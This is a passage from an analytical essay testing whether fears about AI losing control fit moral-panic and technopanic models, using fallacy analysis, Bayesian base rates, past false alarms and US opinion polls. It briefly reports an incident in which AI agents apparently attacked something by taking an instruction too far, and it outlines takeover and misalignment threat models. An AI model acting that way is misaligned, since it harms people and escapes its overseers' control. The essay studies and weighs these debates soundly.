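Opponents of AI rules make fear appeals too. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Thierer and Nicholas Thielman responded in R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026). They predict "extremely destructive and dangerous consequences" if the bill passes and announce "a new age of AI radicalism". Their reasoning follows Walton's pattern, in which a speaker describes a frightening future, names an action that would bring it about, and concludes that nobody should take that action.

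The warning's form does not make it false, and the same is true of warnings about AI. The bill provides for prison sentences of up to 20 years, an indefinite pause on AI development and a new cabinet department. Because anyone can read the bill, Thierer and Thielman have better evidence for what it contains than anyone has for what a superintelligence would do.

Their predictions are less well supported. They expect grave damage to innovation, competition, growth, competitiveness, national security and free speech. Kaufmann found a similar habit of always asserting the worst case in the arguments for the Iraq War. Some of these harms are linked, since a long pause would plausibly slow both innovation and growth, but the danger to speech needs a separate argument. They also suggest that the bill's true purpose may be government control instead of safety.

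The chance that such a bill becomes law also matters. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), a Cato Institute post, also opposes heavy-handed rules but notes that any legislation must survive a veto from a president who favours light regulation. Thierer and Thielman acknowledge that it is tempting to dismiss the ideas as too radical, but answer that politicians and the press are openly discussing them. People who warn about AI respond in much the same way when others call their scenarios far-fetched.

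Thierer's evidence from Europe does not rule out other causes, a weakness he also found in research on violent games. In an interview published by the Manhattan Institute, he attributes Europe's shortage of large technology companies to precautionary policies and a cultural fear of failure, which he says dried up venture capital. This explanation is plausible, but Europe also differs from the United States in its languages, capital markets and the size of its national markets, and these differences could explain part of the gap.

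Andreessen invests in AI companies and so stands to lose from strict rules, while a safety organisation may raise money from fear, so motives give no reason to prefer either side. Thierer, at least, has been consistent when his opponents faced government control. In June 2026, after the US government made Anthropic take down AI models, he and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute objected to "this escalation of government intervention" and said the objection held even for readers who disliked Anthropic's views on regulation. Their comments appear in R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026).

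Some opponents of regulation argue that its harms are the irreversible ones. Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* warns that powers acquired to manage hypothetical risks tend to persist and expand, and may be harder to undo than any single technology. The Mann Act, which outlived the white slave scare by more than a century, gives this argument some support. Legislators can partly remedy the problem by giving a law an expiry date, as Thierer recommended in 2013, or by repealing it later, but neither remedy would help against an AI system that people could no longer control.

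One can also oppose broad AI rules without diagnosing a panic. Stout (2026), in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, assumes that AI is risky, as electricity and aviation are, and asks where each risk arises and whether a proposed rule addresses it there. A legislator can ask this about a particular bill without first deciding whether its supporters are frightened, sincere or paid.

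## The reply that AI warnings are ordinary hazard warnings

A legislator who asks where a risk arises, as Stout advises, is treating AI like any other hazard. Some people who fear losing control of AI want it treated this way. They compare their warnings to those about asbestos or a new drug, where specialists describe how harm could occur and others check whether they are right. On this view, the warnings don't fit the framings of moral panic, technology panic or threat inflation.

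### Specialists, arguments and tests

The history of the worry supports this reply. Moral panic theory and ITIF's cycle describe alarm that spreads through campaigners and the press, but specialists discussed loss of control for decades before most of the public heard of it. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), a sceptical paper, traces the argument to the mathematician I. J. Good and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Good speculated in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a better one still, and so on. Bostrom made a longer case in 2014. Bareis and colleagues, also sceptics, describe a "once-niche debate confined to expert circles and science fiction novels". The novels give sceptics some support, but Good had no AI product to sell, so threat inflation hardly explains his warning, though it may still explain what companies say today.

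Moral panic theory also fits poorly with who is raising the alarm and what they fear. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* calls the alarm a moral panic but finds that it departs from Cohen's model in two ways. Its main promoters are the heads, chief scientists and investors of AI companies rather than outside moral entrepreneurs, and its target is an imagined, hyper-capable version of commercial software rather than a marginalised group of people. These changes leave little of the model Cohen based on the Mods and Rockers. Garland's distinction between risk scares and moral panics also counts against the label, because a machine that nobody could switch off would be a material hazard under any moral code.

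The worry rests on a three-step argument: AI that improves AI sets off an intelligence explosion, the explosion produces a superintelligence, and the superintelligence has goals that lead it to kill people. Anyone who rejects the conclusion can say which step fails. *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many users worry about AI, objects to comparing the worry with old claims that electricity would destroy society. It argues that putting the existential risk from AI above 1% "stands up quite well against most current scrutiny".

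*Humanity in the Age of AI* checked each link against the record of 2023 to 2025. It found no sustained recursive self-improvement, no AI with strategic awareness of its own and no lethal misalignment that resisted correction. The first finding is now out of date, since Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI was already helping to build its successors. But the exercise still supports the reply, because it shows that observers can check a link, which in this case looked absent in 2025 and partly present a year later.

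Other sceptics say the case cannot be checked. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) write that the title of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, leads readers to expect evidence that the book does not supply. They have a stake in the matter, since critics tell them that their own work will destroy the world. Bareis and colleagues, writing from a university, similarly complain that such futures "can neither be proven or disproven" and that readers can only judge how plausible they are.

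The two sides are partly talking about different claims. Researchers can test whether AI speeds up AI research, or whether a model pursues goals that nobody gave it, but they would have to build a superintelligence to test whether it would kill everyone. The comparison with asbestos therefore holds well for the earlier claims and poorly for the claim about extinction.

Specialists can also raise false alarms, even when they have arguments. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post gives the example of "grey goo", the fear in the early 2000s that tiny self-copying machines would spread out of control. Around 2005 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology warned of an arms race, wanted a single international body to control development, and expected the technology within ten years. Engineers then found the physics far harder than the forecasters had assumed, and work stalled. The commenter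 adds that some believers, Yudkowsky among them, went on to warn about AI in the same language. The AI case already differs in that companies keep releasing more capable systems, while the nanomachines never arrived.

Specialists also did not develop the AI argument mainly in scientific journals. Bareis and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that blogs, books and commentaries dominated the debate. The other side has a similar weakness, since Oimann, Chomanski and Prunkl (2025) observe that criticism of the existential-risk narrative appears particularly in the popular media.

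### When the origin of a belief matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a belief because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him while he dozed and saw a snake seize its own tail. He was right about the structure, even though dozing is an unreliable way to do chemistry.

The argument in *Why They Disagree* that talk of extinction can be dismissed as male status anxiety commits this fallacy, because AI could be dangerous even if such anxiety drove every campaigner. Elsewhere in the study, a speaker argues that the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons fails. Whether or not that argument is correct, it addresses AI itself rather than the campaigners' motives.

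Sceptics have a better answer than the fallacy. Most people cannot check the argument about superintelligence for themselves and have to rely on those who say they have, so it matters a great deal to them how the belief came about. A smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast gives little reason to leave the house, though it does not prove that the house is safe. Likewise, if people would be warning about AI whether or not it was dangerous, their warnings carry little information.

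*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes this argument against forecasts of extinction, which it describes as speculation "laundered through pseudo-quantification". It concedes that by the time there is concrete evidence of such a risk, it may be too late to act, but replies that governments must set priorities and that they do not worry much about an alien invasion. A commenter on *the technology bucket error*, another forum post, applies the same argument to the public. The commenter agrees with the post that "tech=good or tech=bad" cannot be a premise about AI, but thinks that many people, perhaps most, are biased towards pessimism about anything new while they use last decade's inventions without hesitation.

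This answer lowers confidence in the warning without showing that it is false. It also doesn't work against someone who sets out the argument and the test results, because others can inspect them without having to trust the speaker. Bias may also work in the opposite direction, towards the complacency that some speakers in *Why They Disagree* described. To know how far to discount a warning, one needs to know how much more often such warnings are false than true.

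### What a resemblance to past panics is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how such a discount works. If 100 of 1,000 warnings about new technologies are true, a warning has a 10% chance of being true before anyone looks at the details. If 90% of the false warnings and 60% of the true ones resemble past panics, with lurid headlines and tireless campaigners, that makes 810 false warnings and 60 true ones. A warning that resembles past panics therefore has a 60 in 870 chance of being true, or about 7%.

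Noticing the resemblance lowers the estimated chance from 10% to about 7%. Almost all precautions that made sense at 10% would still make sense at 7%.

The general rule, which statisticians call Bayes' theorem, is easiest to state in odds:

odds after = odds before × (share of true warnings that resemble panics ÷ share of false alarms that do)

In the example the odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying by 60/90 gives 2 to 27, the same 7%. Other invented inputs give other answers:

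| Chance before | False alarms that resemble panics | True warnings that resemble panics | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 60% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 100% | 60% | 6.3% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 90% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 60% | 40% |
| 1% | 90% | 60% | 0.7% |

Sceptics usually try to show that false alarms look like panics. Even if all of them did, the resemblance would lower the chance that a warning is true only from 10% to 6.3%. To lower it below 1%, fewer than about 8% of true warnings could look like panics. A sceptic who wants to dismiss AI fears because they look like a panic therefore has to study the warnings that came true.

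In the same example, 40 true warnings and 90 false ones out of the 1,000 do not resemble a panic, so a warning in this group has a 31% chance of being true. If defenders of the AI warnings are right that no panic framing fits, the lack of resemblance would support the warnings more strongly than a resemblance would count against them.

### Choosing the past cases

Sceptics often take the calculation's starting figure from history. James Lewis of CSIS treats AI as one more in a long line of panics and writes that every earlier one was mistaken. Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth make the argument more carefully in *Historical predictions that technology would bring calamity have largely failed*, which places today's anxiety in a long economic history.

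A collection of failed alarms, such as the Pessimists Archive, cannot show how often warnings prove right, because it leaves out the ones that did. Someone who collected only the warnings about tobacco, asbestos, leaded petrol, thalidomide and acid rain, which all proved right, would conclude by the same method that warnings are reliable.

The proper remedy is a list of warnings chosen without regard to how they turned out. The Effective Altruism Forum post says its author asked several people for such a list and found none. It proposes recording whether the people who built a technology were among those who feared it, and whether the fear could have survived scrutiny at the time.

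Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closest, in a study of health warnings reviewed in Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*. Mazur took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that Edward Lawless had collected in a 1977 book. Using the better science available a generation later, he judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Resources for the Future's *Does the Media Raise False Alarms About Technological Risks?* lists oral contraceptives, the flavouring MSG, asbestos and X-rays among the cases.

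Mazur found that warnings were more often true when the news came from normal research at a recognised scientific institution than when it came from an official or an advocacy group. They were also more often true when they appeared alone than amid other health scares. Warnings that sources or journalists had pushed hard for coverage were no more or less likely to be true. So if "resembles a panic" just means loud publicity, the two shares in the calculation are about equal and the estimate should not change.

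The selection was not fully blind. Doctors had established the harm of thalidomide, a sedative that caused birth defects, well before Lawless wrote, and Mazur looked for patterns after reaching his verdicts. A sample of 31 health controversies is also weak evidence of how often warnings of a machine takeover come true. His clues give mixed results for AI, since the warnings come from published experiments as well as open letters, and they appear alongside many other fears. Rachel Carson's warning about the pesticide DDT would have scored badly on both clues, because she was a writer rather than a research scientist and her book *Silent Spring* appeared soon after two other scares, a false one over cranberries and a true one over thalidomide.

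Sceptics' lists of false alarms include some real hazards. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter by Hansen and Tickner in a European Environment Agency report, checked 88 alleged cases of needless regulation against current scientific reviews. Many of the cases came from Wildavsky, whom Thierer follows. About a third of the 88 turned out to be real risks, and another third were still scientifically unsettled. Wildavsky had argued, for example, that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, but a federal programme reported in 1996 that it had damaged sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir. Only four cases were clear mistakes: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and rules on saccharin, food irradiation and a maize disease.

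The figure of four in 88 depends on a strict definition. Hansen and Tickner counted a case only if a government had regulated and scientists had since become highly confident that the suspected risk was absent. The claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism was a false alarm by ordinary standards, but it does not count because no regulator acted on it. The chapter is good evidence that critics of precaution mislabel real hazards, but it does not show that false alarms are rare.

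Whether a past warning proved true is also open to argument. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, has compared fear of AI to old fears of coffee. In the 2025 blog post *the doomers were right*, algon33 answers that coffee houses did breed revolutions, as their critics feared, and that machines did put textile workers out of work, but thinks the benefits were worth it. Anyone compiling a list of past warnings would have to decide whether to count one as true if it predicted the effect correctly but misjudged whether people would regret it.

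Base rates are especially hard to apply to extinction. *red teaming existential risk from ai* notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and argues that any estimate "ought to start from zero". But people could never observe any other rate, since nobody would be left to record an extinction. And if an estimate starts at exactly zero, no evidence can ever raise it, because zero multiplied by any ratio is still zero. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, instead tried many comparison groups, which gave chances of human extinction from advanced AI by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which comparison is chosen, and justifying that choice requires an argument about AI.

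### The ethics of the label

Garland points out that outsiders nearly always apply the label "moral panic", and that the people they apply it to would reject it. He calls it "the analyst's revenge" on people who label others, and thinks scholarly language cannot fully hide the label's aggression. He therefore proposes an "ethics of attribution", under which an analyst considers the scale of an event and the people it harmed before using the term.

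His main example is that specialists refused to call the reaction to September 11 a moral panic. He suspects they thought the term was accurate but taboo. Books and articles began to use it six years later, once grief had eased. The specialists held back out of decency, and such restraint is not evidence that a fear is justified. In debates about AI, it is most relevant to harm to children, where bereaved parents may be among those raising the alarm. Fears about loss of control involve no bereaved families, so their critics have less reason to hold back out of tact.

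Wrongly labelling a fear a moral panic can itself do harm. Garland recounts that in the 1970s many criminologists used "moral panic" to dismiss claims that crime was rising or that people had reason to feel unsafe. Recorded crime kept rising. Jock Young, who may have been the first to use the phrase in print, then led a group of left-wing criminologists who resolved to "take crime seriously". Those who had dismissed the fears wrongly assumed that a public reaction with its own momentum had no real problem behind it.

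A panic and a real problem can also exist at the same time. In the early 1990s Britain had a scare over satanic ritual abuse of children that seems to have had no basis, and some innocent people were still in prison because of it when Garland wrote in 2008. Ordinary child abuse was nevertheless real and common throughout. Most of the response to child abuse was therefore justified, but the part driven by the satanic scare was not, and an analyst would have been wrong to give a single verdict on all of it.

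### Cohen on denial

Cohen came to think that sociologists had studied only half of the subject. His later book *States of Denial* deals with atrocities and suffering that people avoid acknowledging. He distinguished three forms of denial. In literal denial, people say that nothing happened. In interpretive denial, they say that something happened but it was not what it seems. In implicatory denial, they admit that it happened but say it was not really bad, or was justified.

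He told Vice that a theory of social reaction is not very significant if it covers only overreaction. He gave the example of an incest case that people had covered up for two decades, and said that "what we actually needed there was a good moral panic". In *Whose side were we on?* (2011) he conceded that the panics sociologists choose to study are "invariably bad", and argued that students of the subject have to take sides over which panics are good. This concession from the founder of the field means that the published cases of moral panic are a selected sample, much like the newspaper clippings.

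Brisman and South (2015), in *New “Folk Devils,” Denials and Climate Change*, used Cohen's ideas to analyse organised opposition to climate science. People who fear AI could try the same with its sceptics. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a literal denier would say that the agents attacked nothing, an interpretive one that they merely took an instruction too far, and an implicatory one that nobody was hurt. But nobody was hurt, and an agent may well have taken an instruction too far. A statement that fits one of Cohen's forms of denial can still be true, as can a warning that resembles a panic. Denial means reacting less than the danger warrants, so accusing someone of it requires the same estimate of the danger as accusing them of panic. Climate scientists had measurements to support their estimate, whereas the two sides of the AI debate dispute how great the danger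 of loss of control is.

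## Whether concern about AI has followed the panic cycle

The panic cycle predicts how public fear will change, so opinion polls can test it even before we know how dangerous AI is. ITIF's stages imply four predictions.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Fear falls as more people use the technology | Use grows for several years while answers to the same poll question show fear holding steady or rising |
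| Media attention to the danger peaks and then fades | Coverage of the danger stays high, or keeps reaching new peaks |
| The feared harms do not appear | Harms that critics named happen on roughly the scale they expected |
| Critics move on to a newer technology | The same people are still warning about the same technology years later |

Fading coverage would not by itself vindicate ITIF, because Orben's account also predicts it.

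ITIF lists the stages in order but doesn't date them. Two statements from the same side of the debate come closer to a timetable. In a 2011 essay on Technology Liberation Front, Thierer estimated that a new technopanic begins every three to five years and crowds out the last one, and that the cycles were speeding up. He admitted that there was no standard measure of a panic's severity. In 2016, ITIF's *Pew Survey Offers Further Evidence of the Privacy Panic Cycle* predicted that if pollsters repeated their questions "in a few years", they would find less concern about privacy with newer devices, such as smart thermostats.

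### The technologies charted in 2015

Castro and McQuinn's 2015 report placed several technologies on the curve. According to Henwood, it put facial recognition and behavioural advertising, which targets people based on their online activity, near the peak of fear. Fear of wearable devices, drones and connected household devices was still rising, and the chart also included connected cars. If the placements were right, fear of facial recognition and behavioural advertising should have started to fall soon afterwards.

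The best long record of attitudes to behavioural advertising is a review of surveys for Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation. *The Evolution of Consumer Attitudes Toward Online Tracking, 1995-2019* (McInnis, 2020) describes internet users as cautious until 2004, confident from 2005 to 2010, savvy from 2011 to 2015, when more of them changed their privacy settings, and critical from 2016 to 2019. The move from caution to confidence fits ITIF's cycle well, but users then became more critical in the years when the 2015 chart implied that fear would fall. Meanwhile, people kept buying smart speakers, televisions and toys that collect data around the clock.

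McInnis's four periods are a broad interpretation, not a measured trend, because she combined many surveys that asked different questions and Consumer Reports wants a federal privacy law. Some of her figures support ITIF's argument. In 1995, 12% of people already online worried "a lot" about privacy in the computer age, compared with 20% of everyone surveyed. Being online may have reassured them, although the most worried people may also have stayed offline.

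She also gives a reason to distrust the calm years. Advertisers learned from public anger over a series of tracking scandals that people more readily accept tracking they cannot see. In 2000, 54% of adult internet users thought tracking harmful because it invaded their privacy, yet 56% could not identify a cookie, then the main tracking tool. Some of the later confidence may have come from people not noticing the tracking rather than learning that it was harmless.

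Thierer's timetable fits events less well than ITIF's chart does. He dated the panic over online tracking to the late 2000s, so a newer panic should have displaced it by about 2015, but ITIF's chart still placed it near its peak that year. Legislators then acted on the concern. The European Union's data protection regulation took effect in 2018, and California passed a consumer privacy law the same year.

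Some warnings about facial recognition and drones came true, although ITIF's *The Privacy Panic Cycle* (2015) asserts that dire privacy warnings "routinely fail to materialize". Brookings' *Police surveillance and facial recognition* describes reports that Baltimore police used facial recognition in 2015 to identify people protesting the death of Freddie Gray. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security sent drones and helicopters to watch protests in at least 15 cities. By then, San Francisco had banned its own agencies, including the police, from using facial recognition.

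Critics also feared that the software would misidentify people, especially members of minorities. CSIS's *Facial Recognition and Fear* supports the sceptics on this point, finding that the technology was becoming more accurate and less biased without any need for new policy. But greater accuracy does not ease the fear of surveillance, because more reliable software is better at picking protesters out of a crowd.

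Warnings about connected cars also had some basis. A Jeep had been hacked, and in January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission accused General Motors of collecting and selling information on drivers' locations and habits without proper consent.

ITIF was right that people would buy devices that had worried them. In 2015 it complained that seven in ten consumers would not use Google Glass, spectacles with a built-in camera, because of privacy concerns. Google had already discontinued the product. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that by February 2026, 37% of American adults had a smartwatch and 35% a smart speaker. But smartwatches do not film strangers, so their popularity does not show that people stopped objecting to Google Glass.

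ITIF's best evidence that fear itself declines comes from surveys about older practices. In a 2005 survey, 15% of respondents agreed that employers should use cameras to catch thieving staff, but 54% of Americans found this acceptable in 2016. In 2004, 52% worried about how much information supermarkets collected, while only 32% found loyalty cards an unacceptable exchange for savings in 2016. ITIF acknowledges that these surveys used different methods. The loyalty-card figures also measure different attitudes, since a shopper can worry about how much information a supermarket collects and still accept the discount.

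The 2016 survey also found that people considered older technologies more acceptable than newer ones, which ITIF attributed to familiarity. But a technology that people reject seldom lasts long enough to become familiar, so surveys about old technologies mostly cover ones the public was willing to accept. The comparison therefore exaggerates how much people's attitudes change.

### Use of AI and concern about it

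The evidence on AI is better because pollsters have repeated their questions. Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, reports that 37% were more concerned than excited in 2021 and 38% in 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of 2022, and the figure was 52% in 2023.

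The table compares what has happened since then with the spread of ChatGPT. It also includes young adults' answers to a question that the polling company Gallup asks with Bentley University.

| Share of Americans | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who use ChatGPT (Pew) | 18% | 23% | 34% | 44% |
| Adults more concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
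| Adults aged 18 to 29 who think AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Grady and Castro were right in May 2023 that fear was rising. In their model, fear then falls as people use the tools, but concern stayed level for three years while the share of adults using ChatGPT more than doubled. The small changes in Pew's figures mean little, since Pew Research Center (2026) gives a margin of error of 1.8 percentage points for the latest survey.

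Pew changed the wording of some questions between surveys. Roser (2026) points out in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and briefly explained what they were. This makes the rise in concern since 2021 a little uncertain, but does not affect the flat trend since 2023. Pew also changed its question about using ChatGPT in 2026, but use had already nearly doubled by 2025.

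Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults of all ages who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. In 2025, the fall was reasonable evidence that Deflating Fears had begun. The later rise came even though the share of Americans who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI had grown from 64% to 70% in two years. ITIF's model allows for "micropanics" after the peak, but this rise reversed nearly all of the earlier fall.

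A third series also turned upwards. In March 2026, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac University's pollsters that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) reports that this was 11 points higher than the previous April. Yet in Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share who thought AI already affected their daily lives a lot stayed at 21%. People became more pessimistic without noticing much more effect on their own lives, which fits ITIF's view that alarm spreads by hearsay. But ITIF also expected hearsay to have less influence as people gained experience.

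Young adults fit the panic cycle least well. Adults under 50 are about twice as likely as older ones to use ChatGPT, so if using AI reduces fear, concern should have fallen fastest among the young. Pew Research Center found that concern was still rising among adults under 30, whereas most of the increase among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years after 2021. Worry about jobs is one likely reason. The share of Gallup's respondents under 30 who expect AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Using AI may still calm individuals whose fears would otherwise have grown more, and only a study that followed the same people over time could rule that out.

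ITIF is right that users discover benefits. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of adults think chatbots help their productivity and 5% think chatbots hurt it. Since only 49% use chatbots, about three in five users find them helpful for productivity. Yet 40% of adults expect AI to have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, and 16% expect a positive one. They are less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31% expecting a negative effect and 23% a positive one. The title of a September poll report, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), describes the same combination. Many Americans evidently see the benefits and still believe the warnings, whereas ITIF assumes that people stop believing the warnings once they see the benefits.

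Experience can also make a technology more worrying, for example when financial advisers learn that AI does their work better than they expected. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI performs worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice.

These questions measure general unease, and most of them let people answer with jobs, privacy or anything else in mind. Quinnipiac asked directly about extinction in September 2026, and 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Roser takes this to mean that most Americans believe the risk exists. The result counts against the claim, in a summary of Weiss-Blatt's newsletter, that stories of extinction failed to resonate with the public. But "could potentially" makes the question easy to agree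 with, the poll took place in the same month as Coxon's warning, and a single poll cannot show whether this fear is rising or falling.

Coxon's warning seems to have had little effect on how people judge the pace of AI. In February 2026, 63% of Pew's respondents thought AI was advancing too quickly. In October, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported a figure of 64% from AP-NORC. The two polls may not be strictly comparable, but the difference would probably be bigger if a wave of alarming news drove opinion.

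### The peak that Weiss-Blatt saw in 2024

Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher, has written yearly reviews of the AI panic. In Techdirt's *2023* (2023), she dated its start to June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine told journalists that the company's chatbot was sentient. She called "human extinction from AI" one of the most prominent trends of 2023. In Techdirt's *2024* (2024), she wrote that the panic had "reached a peak and then fell down" and, using ITIF's term, that it had reached the "point of practicality".

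Her evidence for the fall was political. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the European Union's AI Act, had said the law might have set the bar too high. California's governor had vetoed SB-1047, a bill to make AI developers liable for certain harms, and Donald Trump was choosing officials who seemed less likely to listen to talk of doom. These events show that the warnings had lost influence over some policymakers. In ITIF's model, however, the Point of Practicality comes when most people no longer believe the alarm, and in August 2024 Pew still found 51% of respondents more concerned than excited. One reader commented under the article that the panic was, "if anything", higher than before.

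Attention to the danger also returned. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) places the bleak April forecast *AI 2027* at the centre of the year's "doom discourse" and jokes that even Vice President JD Vance had seen it. Weiss-Blatt had described a backlash against people who warned about AI, but by December 2025 Fortune's *Silicon Valley's tone-deaf take on the AI backlash will matter in 2026* (2025) was predicting growing public and political hostility towards the technology itself. In September 2026 Coxon's post drew its 150 million views.

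Weiss-Blatt's 2024 review ended by saying that the cycle had not yet reached "the point of reckoning", and her later articles treat the panic as still under way. In April 2026 she complained that the documentary *The AI Doc* "absorbs the panic rather than investigates it".

Castro counted news stories about RFID tags, but neither yearly review does this for AI. A useful count would have to separate articles about AI's dangers from the growing coverage of AI as a business, which would raise the total whatever journalists thought of the risk. Without such a count, nobody can say exactly when coverage of the dangers peaked. But attention has come in repeated waves since 2023, and that does not fit well with a curve that has one peak.

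The critics have not moved on either. Weiss-Blatt's 2024 review listed Eliezer Yudkowsky, Connor Leahy and Dan Hendrycks among the leading voices of 2023, and all three appear in the documentary she reviewed in 2026. Tristan Harris fits ITIF's description better, because he campaigned against social media before he turned to AI. His case is ambiguous, though, since someone honestly looking for dangerous technologies would also turn to a newer one that seemed more dangerous.

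### Parrots and the harms that ITIF ruled out

Grady and Castro were confident partly because they thought language models merely "parrot data they have been exposed to". When Senator Chris Murphy claimed that ChatGPT had taught itself advanced chemistry, they replied that it was only repeating what people had already written about it.

The same report contains evidence against its description of ChatGPT as a parrot. Just before that description, Grady and Castro defended the program against the linguist Noam Chomsky, who had called its understanding superficial. Chomsky had argued that a chatbot would misread "John is too stubborn to talk to" as meaning that John refuses to talk to others. Grady and Castro answered that ChatGPT recognised both this meaning and the correct one, that others find John too stubborn to approach.

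Murphy was wrong to suggest that ChatGPT had decided to study chemistry. But current models write most of the code at the large AI companies, and a program that could only repeat its training data could not do this, because programmers constantly need code that nobody has written before. The parrot description is therefore false of current models and can no longer support the claim that fears about AI are like fears about earlier inventions. This does not prove that AI is dangerous, since a capable machine can be safe.

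ITIF has been right about some harms and too confident about others. It called fears of imminent mass unemployment hyperbolic, and mass unemployment has not arrived. On disinformation, it insisted that people, not "A.I. agents" themselves, would be responsible. After the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, it is no longer safe to assume that whenever AI does harm, a person intended it. ITIF also mocked a prediction by Harris and the historian Yuval Noah Harari that by 2028 humans might no longer run the American presidential race.

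### Whether the model can fail

In 2016, ITIF expected concern about new devices to decline within "a few years" as people got used to them. By that standard, the panic cycle has so far failed to predict concern about generative AI. More than three years after ITIF announced a panic over the technology, far more people use it and concern is no lower.

But ITIF attached no such deadline to its 2023 forecast, and its historical cases allow for a much longer wait. It dates the film panic from 1907 to 1932. If AI follows the same course, fear could remain high into the 2040s without contradicting the model.

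An analyst can also choose when the cycle starts. Grady and Castro trace generative AI to a technique proposed in 2014, and the first signs of panic to 2022, when an AI-generated picture won a prize at a state fair. But Castro's reply to Coxon goes back to Elon Musk's warnings of 2014. The alarm has lasted at least twelve years, a long time for a panic, if the feared technology is AI as a whole, but the cycle has barely begun if it is the AI agent. A defender of the panic cycle can treat each new kind of AI as a new technology with its own curve and call any later rise in fear a micropanic.

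No poll can refute the panic cycle model while it has no dates, because its supporters have so many ways to explain an unwelcome result. They could make it testable by choosing a survey question, a level of concern and a date in advance. For example, they might predict that by 2030 the share of Americans who are more concerned than excited about AI will be back below the 38% that Pew recorded just before ChatGPT became popular, while use continues to grow. A fall of that size would be good evidence that familiarity calms people. If concern stayed around 50%, they would have to give up that claim, at least for AI.

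ITIF's advice to legislators needs this more definite kind of model. A legislator who has held off since May 2023, as ITIF advised, has now waited three and a half years, and the panic cycle model does not indicate whether the wait will last another two years or another twenty.

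## Whether the warnings go beyond the evidence

Opinion polls show how many people fear AI, but all three framings also require a judgement that the fear is excessive. Ungar thought nobody could make that judgement about a future harm. But most warnings about the future contain claims that people can check now, such as what a survey found, what a model did in a test, or how sure experts are.

### Signs of disproportion

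Goode and Ben-Yehuda list five signs that concern is out of proportion to the harm. They had measurable harms in mind, such as drug deaths, so some of the signs apply better to AI than others.

| Sign | Can it be used for a harm that has not happened? |
|---|---|
| Exaggerated figures | Yes, by comparing the figure with its source |
| Invented figures | Yes, by asking how anyone arrived at the figure |
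| Invented harms | Only for events that a speaker says have already happened |
| Neglect of equal or worse dangers | Partly, because it requires estimates of both dangers |
| Attention that rises without a rise in danger | With difficulty, because it requires a measure of the danger over time |

Exaggerated figures are the easiest overstatements to find. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, reports that AI researchers put the risk of extinction within 100 years at a mean of 14.4%. The figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. The median answer was 5%, and a minority of very high answers pulled up the mean. The question also covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", which people could survive. A campaigner who tells the public that AI researchers expect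 a 14% chance of extinction therefore overstates the result in two ways.

A figure can also look like evidence but add none. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models the same kind of question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from much of the same text, so their answers are not 241 independent estimates.

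Critics who say that campaigners neglect worse dangers have to compare AI with other threats. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for such a comparison in the survey behind *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). The median expert attributes about 30% of this century's risk of global catastrophe to AI if it progresses slowly, and about two-thirds if it progresses rapidly. By these estimates, someone who worries only about AI neglects most of the danger if progress is slow, but only about a third of it if progress is rapid.

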